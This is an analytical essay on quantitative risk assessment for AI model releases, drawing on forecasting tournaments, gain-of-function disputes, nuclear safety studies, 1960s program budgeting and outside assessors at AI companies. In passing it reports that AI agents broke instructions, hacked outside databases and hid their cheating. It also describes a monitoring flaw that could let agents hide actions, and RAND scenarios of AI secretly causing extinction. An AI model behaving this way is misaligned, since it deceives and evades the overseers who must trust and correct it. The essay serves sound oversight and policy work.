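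De Mooy proposes stating publicly which capabilities trigger a review while keeping the tests themselves secret. US export rules work this way for encryption: officials publish the key length that matters and keep their assessment methods classified. Developers could then predict whether a model needed review before they finished training it. De Mooy also wants developers to be free to release the model when the review period ends, unless officials identify a legal power to restrict it.

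Some laws and bills use the amount of computation in training to decide which models to cover. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and a bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, uses 10²⁶. De Mooy sees such thresholds as a way to screen models, not a measure of risk, because developers can make a model more capable after training with little extra computation.

### Whether cost-benefit reasoning weakens safety limits

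Writing about military AI, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute object that AI developers are replacing society's safety limits with looser ones of their own. They argue that developers and some AI safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China, and speculative existential risks, to justify adopting AI quickly at the expense of safety. Khlaaf and Myers West reject the cost-benefit case for doing so because nobody has shown that the military benefits are real.

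They also object to how AI developers have borrowed terms from engineering. In older industries, a safety case has to show that a particular system, in a particular use, meets an existing limit. AI developers write safety cases for claims such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as one or how unlikely it must be. A reader may therefore assume that the model has met a set limit when none exists.

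They also object to who decides. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much risk is tolerable. He associated decisions based only on the expected cost of direct harm with autocracies, where the choice becomes almost automatic and public values play no part. This criticism applies directly to the highest-net-benefit rule, especially when the company that profits from a release also makes the estimates.

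Parts of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument are out of date. In 2025 they treated the dangerous capabilities that developers warned about as largely speculative, but Astra can now find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems. They do accept some weighing of costs and benefits, writing that deciding how safe is safe enough requires a "risk-benefit trade-off" that society accepts. Starr also based his limit on the risks people already tolerate.

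Anthropic's change of policy in 2026 supports their concern better than most of their own examples. The company replaced a commitment to keep its models' risk acceptable in absolute terms with its own judgement about benefits and competitors. But Anthropic's reason for the change is also a good argument for public limits. The company says it cannot promise to follow its strictest recommendations alone, and that they would probably be best applied by outside bodies with authority over all the relevant developers.

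A legislature could set a risk limit for every developer and require cost-benefit analysis below it, as British nuclear regulators do. It would have to choose that limit and defend a price per life, like the $96 million in the table, to people who would have benefited from the model.

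## Comparing calculation with expert judgement

Anyone who sets a risk limit, or has to comply with one, needs an estimate of the risk. Analysts can build an explicit model, ask experts to estimate its parts, and multiply the estimates. Or an experienced person or a panel can study the test results and judge the case as a whole.

Both methods rely on judgement. In the hypothetical release, someone had to judge that ten people a year would attempt an attack, that safeguards would block 90 percent of the model's help, and that no other route to disaster mattered enough to include. An expert panel makes the same judgements, but its members may combine them in their heads and report only the conclusion.

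An explicit calculation is easier to correct than a panel's verdict that the risk is "acceptable", because outsiders can change any number they disagree with. For example, someone who thinks the safeguards stop only 70 percent of the help can enter that figure and see option A's expected loss triple to $3 billion. But panel members can consider things the calculation leaves out, such as a tester's suspicion that attackers will soon find a cheaper method. A calculation that is easy to correct may still be wrong, so its accuracy needs separate evidence.

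### Scoring forecasts about catastrophic risks

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers.

Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

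The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so their success is a poor reason to use them for catastrophes. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe gets a perfect score until the first catastrophe, and it would never justify spending on prevention.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI. By July 2025, AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. An analyst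 therefore can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that experts always underestimate new technology.

The people who did best on the 38 questions disagreed about extinction, and the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risks. The scores therefore don't show whether the specialists' estimate of a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is better than the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent.

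AI models may soon replace some of the human forecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. *The copier line*, an analysis of those scores, reports an objection from Good Judgment, a forecasting company, that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, so the comparison was between improving models and an old human result. Even if the comparison was fair, it covered questions that resolve within months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts of extinction.

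### Two surveys on AI and biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has also collected forecasts that are much more relevant to a release decision. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

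Most participants expected AI to pass that test after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

A later survey found the opposite error. The nonprofit Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. All of them had internet access, and a randomly chosen group also had AI models, some without their biological safeguards. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 77 people had predicted. The table gives the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

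| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work, and their forecasts were the furthest from the result, though the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The trial was small, with about four people succeeding with AI and five without it. It could easily have missed a modest effect, but it was large enough to show that the forecast of 27 percent was much too high. It tested models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best.

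Experts had thus expected high test scores too late and practical help too early. Their probabilities for an epidemic depend on both. The first panel estimated that the risk would be five times higher once AI passed the virology test. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked a different panel about much the same event after AI had passed, the median was again 0.3 percent. The test may mean less than the first panel thought, or the second panel may have given it too little weight. The difference matters to a company that has based its safety budget on the fivefold increase.

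### Rare events and the wording of questions

People's estimates of rare risks can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the original report on the 2022 tournament, also includes a survey of 912 college graduates. When respondents were asked for a percentage, their median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample some known odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

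The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. With extinction valued at $80 quadrillion, as in the earlier sections, the expected loss is $1.6 quadrillion on the first answer and $2.7 billion on the second. Either the change of format or the examples could have caused the drop, since the researchers changed both at once. They tested only members of the public, and experts who have thought about the subject for years may have steadier views. But in the surveys that people quote in debates about AI, experts were mostly asked for percentages. Anyone running a new survey could ask in both formats and treat a large gap as a sign that the respondents have no firm estimate.

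Events won't show which answer was right any time soon, because even 20 years without a disaster would barely distinguish a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. If the disaster is extinction, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. *Improving judgments of existential risk* says that debates about long-term risk tend to stall because people "lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims".

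### The gain-of-function dispute

Biologists had a similar debate a decade ago over "gain-of-function" experiments, which make viruses more dangerous in order to study how they might evolve. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for this research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS while it considered the risks and benefits.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered a rough calculation. High-security American laboratories had reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year. Simple models gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread out of control. Multiplying the two gives

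0.2% × (5% to 60%) ≈ 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

They put the death toll of such a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because their lowest inputs, 24 percent of 7 billion people infected and 1 percent of those dying, give about 17 million deaths. That total also fits their low estimate of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory at Erasmus MC in the Netherlands does such experiments, used the same accident records and reached a very different answer. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he estimated that an infection in his laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than six times the age of the Earth.

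The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table shows how much of that gap comes from each of Fouchier's assumptions, for a laboratory with ten workers, and gives the objections in Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply* (2015).

| Fouchier's assumption | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, per authorised worker | 14 | Viral infections have happened in other countries, and many authorised workers spend little time in the laboratory |
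| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of workers | 2.9 | The accident records already include many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Clinical data suggest 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine | 100 | There are no data for this number |
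| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what could spread among people |

Fouchier's estimate starts so low because none of the four infections in the American records involved a virus. But zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15 percent a year (3 ÷ 2,044), which is close to the 0.2 percent Lipsitch and Inglesby had used.

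Multiplying the safety measures together caused more of the gap. Antiviral drugs and quarantine cut the risk 500-fold in Fouchier's calculation, but both work only if somebody notices the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the two measures together can reduce the risk only about tenfold, however well they work in the other nine cases. Fouchier also assumed that accidents would happen inside the specially equipped laboratory. But in three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had removed dangerous material from a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe.

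Fouchier's lower estimate could still be more accurate for that laboratory, which was better protected than the average laboratory in the records. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should give credit for the extra protection, but wanted impartial assessors to decide how much. When Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also challenged the estimate, Fouchier answered in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that Klotz had not justified any other way to adjust for the safety measures.

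The choice of rate matters more when many laboratories do the work. Klotz (2015) calculated the chance that at least one infected worker from 30 laboratories would carry a virus into the community over ten years. The chance is 45 percent using the rate in the CDC's records and 0.03 percent using Fouchier's.

### What the commissioned study achieved

The National Institutes of Health paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent study of gain-of-function research, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the study's three parts: the risk of accidents, the risk of deliberate misuse, and the benefits. Gryphon compared research on modified viruses with research on natural strains, so its main results were changes in risk.

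The government had also asked for the absolute risk of an accident. Gryphon's analysts couldn't provide it because too much data was missing, according to *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017). The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents and no complete count of its high-security laboratories. The analysts found only one source with measurements of human error in biological laboratories, so they borrowed most of their error rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

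Even with borrowed numbers, the study found that human error was the largest part of the accident risk. Workers were about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Earlier assessments had concentrated on the equipment and either left out human error or used one rate for all types of it. The finding was useful for deciding what to do next, whatever the total risk was. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and accident tracking.

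The study did not settle how much risk was acceptable. Ritterson and Casagrande attribute this to its lack of absolute numbers, which they say also distracted from the policy debate. Some readers took an absolute figure from the study anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites it for a yearly chance of 0.002 to 0.1 percent that an accident in American research would cause a pandemic, then multiplies this by eight to include deliberate misuse and research in other countries.

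Publishing a calculation also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. Klotz had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, and *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) examines one chapter. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, repeats Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure of 2 million deaths, although their own inputs give 17 million.

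### The Reactor Safety Study

Until the 1970s, US nuclear regulators relied mainly on cautious design rules and had only qualitative arguments that a severe accident was very unlikely. In 1975 the government published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which estimated accident probabilities by tracing how failures could combine. People remember the study as both overconfident and far-sighted.

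The charge of overconfidence is justified. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The committee also criticised the executive summary for its "soothing tones" and for ignoring the uncertainty in the estimates.

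However, an overconfident estimate could be too high or too low. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said the committee had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, thought the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most. EPRI had an interest in that answer, and such a narrow limit is hard to reconcile with the committee's main finding.

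The claim of foresight is also sound, within limits. The study had identified small leaks of cooling water and operator mistakes as significant contributors to the risk. In 1979, an accident of this kind destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, two months after the NRC had accepted the Lewis committee's criticisms and told its staff to use the method with caution. The accident restored the study's reputation, and the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the study as the founding document of its field.

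One accident can show that analysts were right to worry about small leaks, but it can't confirm the probability they gave. Their foresight also didn't prevent the accident. As with Gryphon's work on laboratories, the most useful result was a better idea of where accidents start, and the least reliable was the estimate of total risk. A developer that builds a similar model for an AI release should expect to learn more from its list of the largest contributors to risk than from its estimate of total risk.

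### Arguments over putting a number on catastrophe

In an essay in Breakthrough Journal, a magazine about technology and the environment, two writers object to arguments over "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. They say they have no special expertise in AI but have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They want people to look at how a disaster would happen and at the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims about its probability.

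One of their targets is a 2025 RAND study of ways AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, but thought AI could plausibly do so by secretly producing enough powerful greenhouse gases. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. This is a good objection, but they could make it only because RAND had described its scenarios. It counts more against a bare p(doom), which nobody can examine in this way, than against detailed risk models.

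The essay also argues that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety, because a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if some people survived. Expected losses support this, since at $10 million per life, a war that killed a billion people would cost $10 quadrillion, an eighth of the figure for extinction. If AI is more than eight times as likely to cause such a war as to cause extinction, the war adds more to the expected loss, but p(doom) doesn't count it.

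The essay is less convincing when it gives little weight to AI acting on motives of its own. A risk model needs estimates of how often AI systems get around their controls and how much damage they could do, whether or not the systems have motives. The essay itself recounts that, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke instructions, hacked into outside databases and hid their cheating.

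Forecasts expressed in words can be vague. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who identified superforecasters, says that an expert's "distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 percent chance, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*. Prominent experts have little reason to be more precise, because a wrong number could damage their reputation.

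People relying on unaided judgement can also neglect scale. A panel might call options A and C of the invented release "low risk" because 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 both sound small, although C causes 900 more expected deaths. A calculation that includes both probabilities shows that difference. It also gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, while the graduates in the survey changed their answers by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

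Interested parties can influence both methods. Fouchier had once called the ferret virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but by 2015 described the risk from the work as negligible. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the change was meant to make the experiments seem safer and did not reflect new data. Fouchier cited experiments in which the virus spread less easily than ordinary flu. Both sides had taken a public position on the research before they calculated anything. But critics of a biased calculation can point to a particular number, such as the hundredfold reduction for quarantine, and ask for the evidence.

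### Using both

A company can combine the two methods by asking a panel to judge the whole case and then comparing its answers with the model's. The panel members should write down their estimates before they discuss them or see the model's result. Otherwise the first or most senior person to speak can influence everyone else, and the group loses much of the benefit of having several opinions. That benefit was large in the 2022 tournament, where the median estimate was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

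Discussion alone may not bring people's views closer together. Karger and colleagues found that beliefs hardly converged during the tournament, although its designers had encouraged participants to persuade one another. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, estimates of the epidemic risk moved much closer together after participants learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts. The new evidence probably helped more than further argument would have, but the survey can't separate the effect of the results from that of seeing the forecasts, and closer agreement doesn't prove that the estimates were accurate.

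Suppose five panel members estimate the added chance of disaster from option A, for which the model gives 1 in 10,000.

| Panel member | Added chance per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 |

The median is 1 in 10,000, and the average is 2.9 in 10,000. The tournament's results suggest that the median is the better forecast, but the expected loss depends on the average, so the company should look at both. Leaving extinction aside, option A is still the best choice with either figure, because option B becomes as good only when the risks are ten times the original estimate.

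The fifth member's answer would erase A's advantage, so the reason for it matters more than its effect on the average. Anyone who departs from the model should have to write down which input is wrong, by how much, and what evidence would change their mind. Suppose the fifth member expects attackers to defeat the safeguards completely. With ten attempts a year, the model then gives

10 × 10/100,000 = 1 in 1,000,

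which is the fifth member's estimate. The company now knows what the disagreement is about and can hire outside testers to attack the safeguards before launch. If the fifth member had been worried about a kind of attack missing from the model, the analysts could have added it. The rule should also apply to executives who want to launch despite a high estimate.

The last step is to compare the estimates with what happens. A company can't wait for a catastrophe to test its model, but it can test some of the inputs within months. The invented model uses a rate of ten attempts a year. If the company detects eight in the first three months, ten is almost certainly too low, because at that rate the chance of seeing eight or more would be only about 1 in 240. Eight in three months is a pace of 32 a year, which would more than triple the estimated risk. Detecting only two or three would be weaker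 evidence that ten is right, since the company may have missed others.

Near misses are useful for the same reason. Ritterson and Casagrande describe how a TWA airliner crashed near Washington in 1974, killing 92 people, weeks after a United Airlines flight had narrowly escaped the same danger. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the rest of the industry. The government then set up a system for reporting mistakes without blame, and accident rates have since fallen to about a third of what they were in the early 1970s, though other improvements may explain part of the decline. An analyst in 1974 with only one company's records would have missed the warning, and an AI developer that reviews only its own incidents could miss similar warnings.

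## Getting an organisation to use the analysis

A company can have a good risk model and a careful panel and still launch whatever its executives had already chosen. The US government ran into this problem in the 1960s, when President Johnson tried to spread the Pentagon's program budgeting to other federal agencies.

### Johnson's order of 1965

On August 25, 1965, President Johnson told the civilian agencies to adopt program budgeting. *Looking Back at PPBS* (Havens, 1977) describes what the agencies had to produce. Harry Havens spent ten years in the President's budget office before joining GAO, the audit office of Congress, in 1974.

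Each agency had to write a five-year plan, update it every year, and prepare issue papers on its main policy choices. It also needed "crosswalks", which matched the programs in the plan with the accounts in the ordinary budget. Suppose a program to reduce infant deaths draws $12 million from a construction account, $10 million from salaries and $8 million from grants. If an issue paper persuades officials to spend 10 percent more, somebody still has to decide which accounts get the extra $3 million, because Congress votes money by account.

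Officials were supposed to make the real decisions in the five-year plan and then translate its first year into the budget. But the agencies also kept preparing budgets the old way, and Havens says nobody ever properly linked the two processes. Budget staff felt threatened by the new system. The analysts often left them out, hinting that they should stick to "counting beans", and so lost the help of the people who knew how the government divided up its money.

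In 1971 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies they no longer had to submit the plans, studies and crosswalks. The requirement had lasted about six years.

### Why it failed outside the Pentagon

In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that most agencies had no chance of making PPBS work because they lacked most of the advantages defence had: trained analysts, a stock of earlier studies, and a secretary determined to use them. Welfare and education departments still had to describe everything they did in the new format. Wildavsky believed this work damaged good analysis by taking up analysts' time and discrediting their methods. He wanted to separate analysis from the yearly budget and apply it to a few important problems.

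Wildavsky wanted to loosen the tie between analysis and budgeting. Allen Schick, a scholar of budgeting, drew nearly the opposite lesson in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973). Schick thought the problem was that the two had hardly been connected. The analysts had little influence on the budget because they never became part of the routine officials used to put it together.

Havens accepted most of the criticism of the paperwork but thought the habit of analysis had outlasted it. Budget staff had learned that asking for costs, benefits and later-year effects was useful, and they kept asking as part of their normal work after the requirement ended. Havens thought the system became effective partly because people stopped treating it as special. Harlow (1973), in *On the Decline and Possible Fall of PPBS*, also argued that the useful parts didn't need the overall system, and blamed the system's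 failure on a naive view of politics.

We can't tell from the Pentagon's success whether Wildavsky or Schick was right, because the Pentagon had both the advantages Wildavsky pointed to and the link Schick found missing elsewhere, since its analysts worked under the comptroller. The years after 1971 are a better test. The civilian agencies still had no McNamara or RAND, yet by Havens' account their analysis became useful once budget staff did it themselves. That supports Schick's explanation and counts against Wildavsky's remedy. It also suggests that the damage to analysis didn't last, although Wildavsky was right that agencies could do without most of the documents.

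This evidence is thin, because Havens was describing a change in the office where he had worked and didn't say how many decisions analysis had altered. Other evidence also suggests that the ideas survived. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 required five-year projections, and GAO's *Historical Perspective and Lessons Learned* (1976) compared program evaluation, which GAO was expanding, with Johnson's system. But GAO later described a 1993 law on measuring agencies' results as the latest step in an almost 50-year cycle of attempts to connect spending with performance, which suggests that none of the earlier attempts had fully succeeded.

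Harlow's complaint about politics is a fair criticism of some of the system's promoters, who gave the impression that calculation would replace political choice. Havens doubted that many officials believed this, and thought it absurd that Johnson would accept such a limit on his own freedom. Johnson wanted more information before deciding. His order could make agencies write issue papers but couldn't make agency heads want to read them, which was a serious weakness because analysts depended on those readers. Radin explains in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* that the early analysis offices sat at the top of their organisations and worked for the most senior officials.

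### The Pentagon's system today

The Pentagon never gave up program budgeting. GAO's *The DOD Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System* (1983) found it "extensively developed and flexible", though the study was not fully independent because Pentagon staff took part in it. In 2003 the department added a review of how it had spent the money and renamed the system Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution, or PPBE.

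A system can last without keeping its original influence. Melvin Laird, who became Secretary of Defense in 1969, gave much of the initiative back to the armed services, and Enthoven's old office mostly reviewed their proposals instead of making its own. The Pentagon kept the paperwork under every secretary, including those who had less use for the analysis, while the civilian agencies dropped the paperwork but continued some of the analysis.

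Congress asked for an outside review. The Commission on PPBE Reform (2024) published its final report on March 6, 2024, after two years of work. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the report makes 28 recommendations, and the commission's leaders said the system needed a "fundamental" restructuring to keep up with changes in technology and threats. The commission wanted to replace PPBE with a new Defense Resourcing System. The Congressional Research Service's *PPBE Reform Commission Final Report Recommendations* also lists more modest proposals, including better analytic capabilities, better training for budget staff, and a team to carry out the reforms. Robert Hale, the commission's leader and a former Pentagon comptroller, said the department could act on many of them immediately, but that full reform could take up to five years.

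The Department of Defense has so far chosen to repair PPBE rather than replace it. Its *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* calls PPBE a "cornerstone" of the department and covers 26 initiatives meant to enhance the process by making it more flexible and responsive. The number of initiatives doesn't show whether analysis now changes more decisions, which is harder to achieve.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

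The history suggests four conditions for getting analysis used. The analysts should be independent of the program they judge, and they need access to its data. A decision-maker has to ask for their work, and the work has to reach that person as part of the decision, as Enthoven's memoranda reached McNamara.

An AI company's own safety staff can have executives' attention and the data, but they work for the company that wants to launch. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that a company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It can instead let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

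Six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues. Anthropic withholds the models' design because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share the design when the stakes justify it.

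OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, and this work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire is partly supplying the safety work as well as assessing it.

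In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet.

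Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases also approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the objection is serious and applies partly to Anthropic, which also chooses its own assessors. Anthropic says assessors should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

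Access is also of little use without enough time to examine the material. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as "significantly worse" than a human researcher's.

### What assessors may publish

An assessor's report can put pressure on a company only if people outside the company can read it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals just because a finding is unfavourable.

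Apollo's terms for conversations with staff are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing mistaken rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish facts that only employees remember.

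An earlier pilot at OpenAI allowed much less. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher between July 21 and August 11. The two researchers found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

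| Assessor | Contact with staff | Control over publication | Can the assessor reveal that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Staff encouraged to share information | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Yes, and it can dispute the redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Part of a narrow review of biological and chemical risks | Anthropic must approve publication | Not stated |
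| Apollo at OpenAI | Approved staff, others through OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions | Yes, and it can explain their effect |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Some technical staff | Broad summary only, with redactions | No |

The right to reveal a redaction matters because a reader who sees "no serious problem found" can't otherwise tell whether the company removed a paragraph about one. If the assessor can say that the missing material would change the conclusion, readers at least know to distrust the result, and the company has less to gain from the redaction.

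The terms have improved quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In October, CNA reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what reviewers published, but that Anthropic had become more open during the negotiations. But these are private agreements, so a company can offer worse terms next time.

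### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside assessors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

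Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave for the firing, verbally and without details, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations, and denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

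Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, because the company hasn't said what information the three mishandled. It may have had a good reason to dismiss them. Companies have to be able to enforce their rules, and assessors can't work if companies fear that every conversation will leak. But employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the safest choice is to say nothing. The three researchers wrote that they feared their former colleagues would react this way. OpenAI could reduce this effect without disclosing secrets by publishing rules on what staff may tell an assessor and letting someone outside the management chain review any dismissal that involves one.

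### The missing link to the release decision

The arrangements at AI companies are weakest on the condition that Schick emphasised. The METR and Redwood pilot did lead to engineering work. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, although the evaluators had not checked the repairs. But the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced only let assessors investigate and publish, not delay a launch.

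METR designed its February-to-March exercise to examine whole companies at regular intervals, rather than individual models before release. This approach also covers powerful models that a company uses only in-house. But a company can launch a new model between reports, much as civilian agencies in the 1960s could submit their budgets without waiting for the issue papers.

The assessors' published tasks also cover only the risks and safeguards in a cost-benefit analysis, not the benefits a company expects or the alternatives it considered. In the invented example, an assessor could confirm that option A adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster without learning that the company had counted the option's benefits twice or had never considered vetted access.

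A company could close much of this gap by changing its own procedure. Its board could refuse to consider a launch until it had the analysts' comparison of the options and the assessors' latest findings, and could respond in writing to any finding it overruled. Anthropic's board already has to approve some risk reports, so the company would only need to add the assessors' findings and a written reply. The board wouldn't have to follow the analysis, just as McNamara didn't always follow Enthoven's, though his staff knew he had read it.

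### Signs of misuse

Companies can also use analysis to defend a decision they have already made. One sign is an estimate that changes after the company has chosen a launch date. Suppose the first draft for the invented release puts the added chance of disaster at 12 in 10,000 for option A and a fifth of that for option B. Option A is then worth $8 billion and option B $9.6 billion, so the company should start with vetted access. After the marketing department books the launch, the company cuts the number of attacks it expects by a quarter in a second draft. Option A's added chance of disaster falls to 9 in 10,000, which makes A worth $11 billion and B $10.2 billion.

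The second draft may be right, because analysts should change their estimates when they get new evidence. But if they can't say what the new evidence is, the launch date probably influenced the number. Keeping dated copies of every draft lets a board or an assessor see the change. It also helps to ask the executives, before the analysis begins, what result would make them delay, because the analysis isn't worth doing if no result would.

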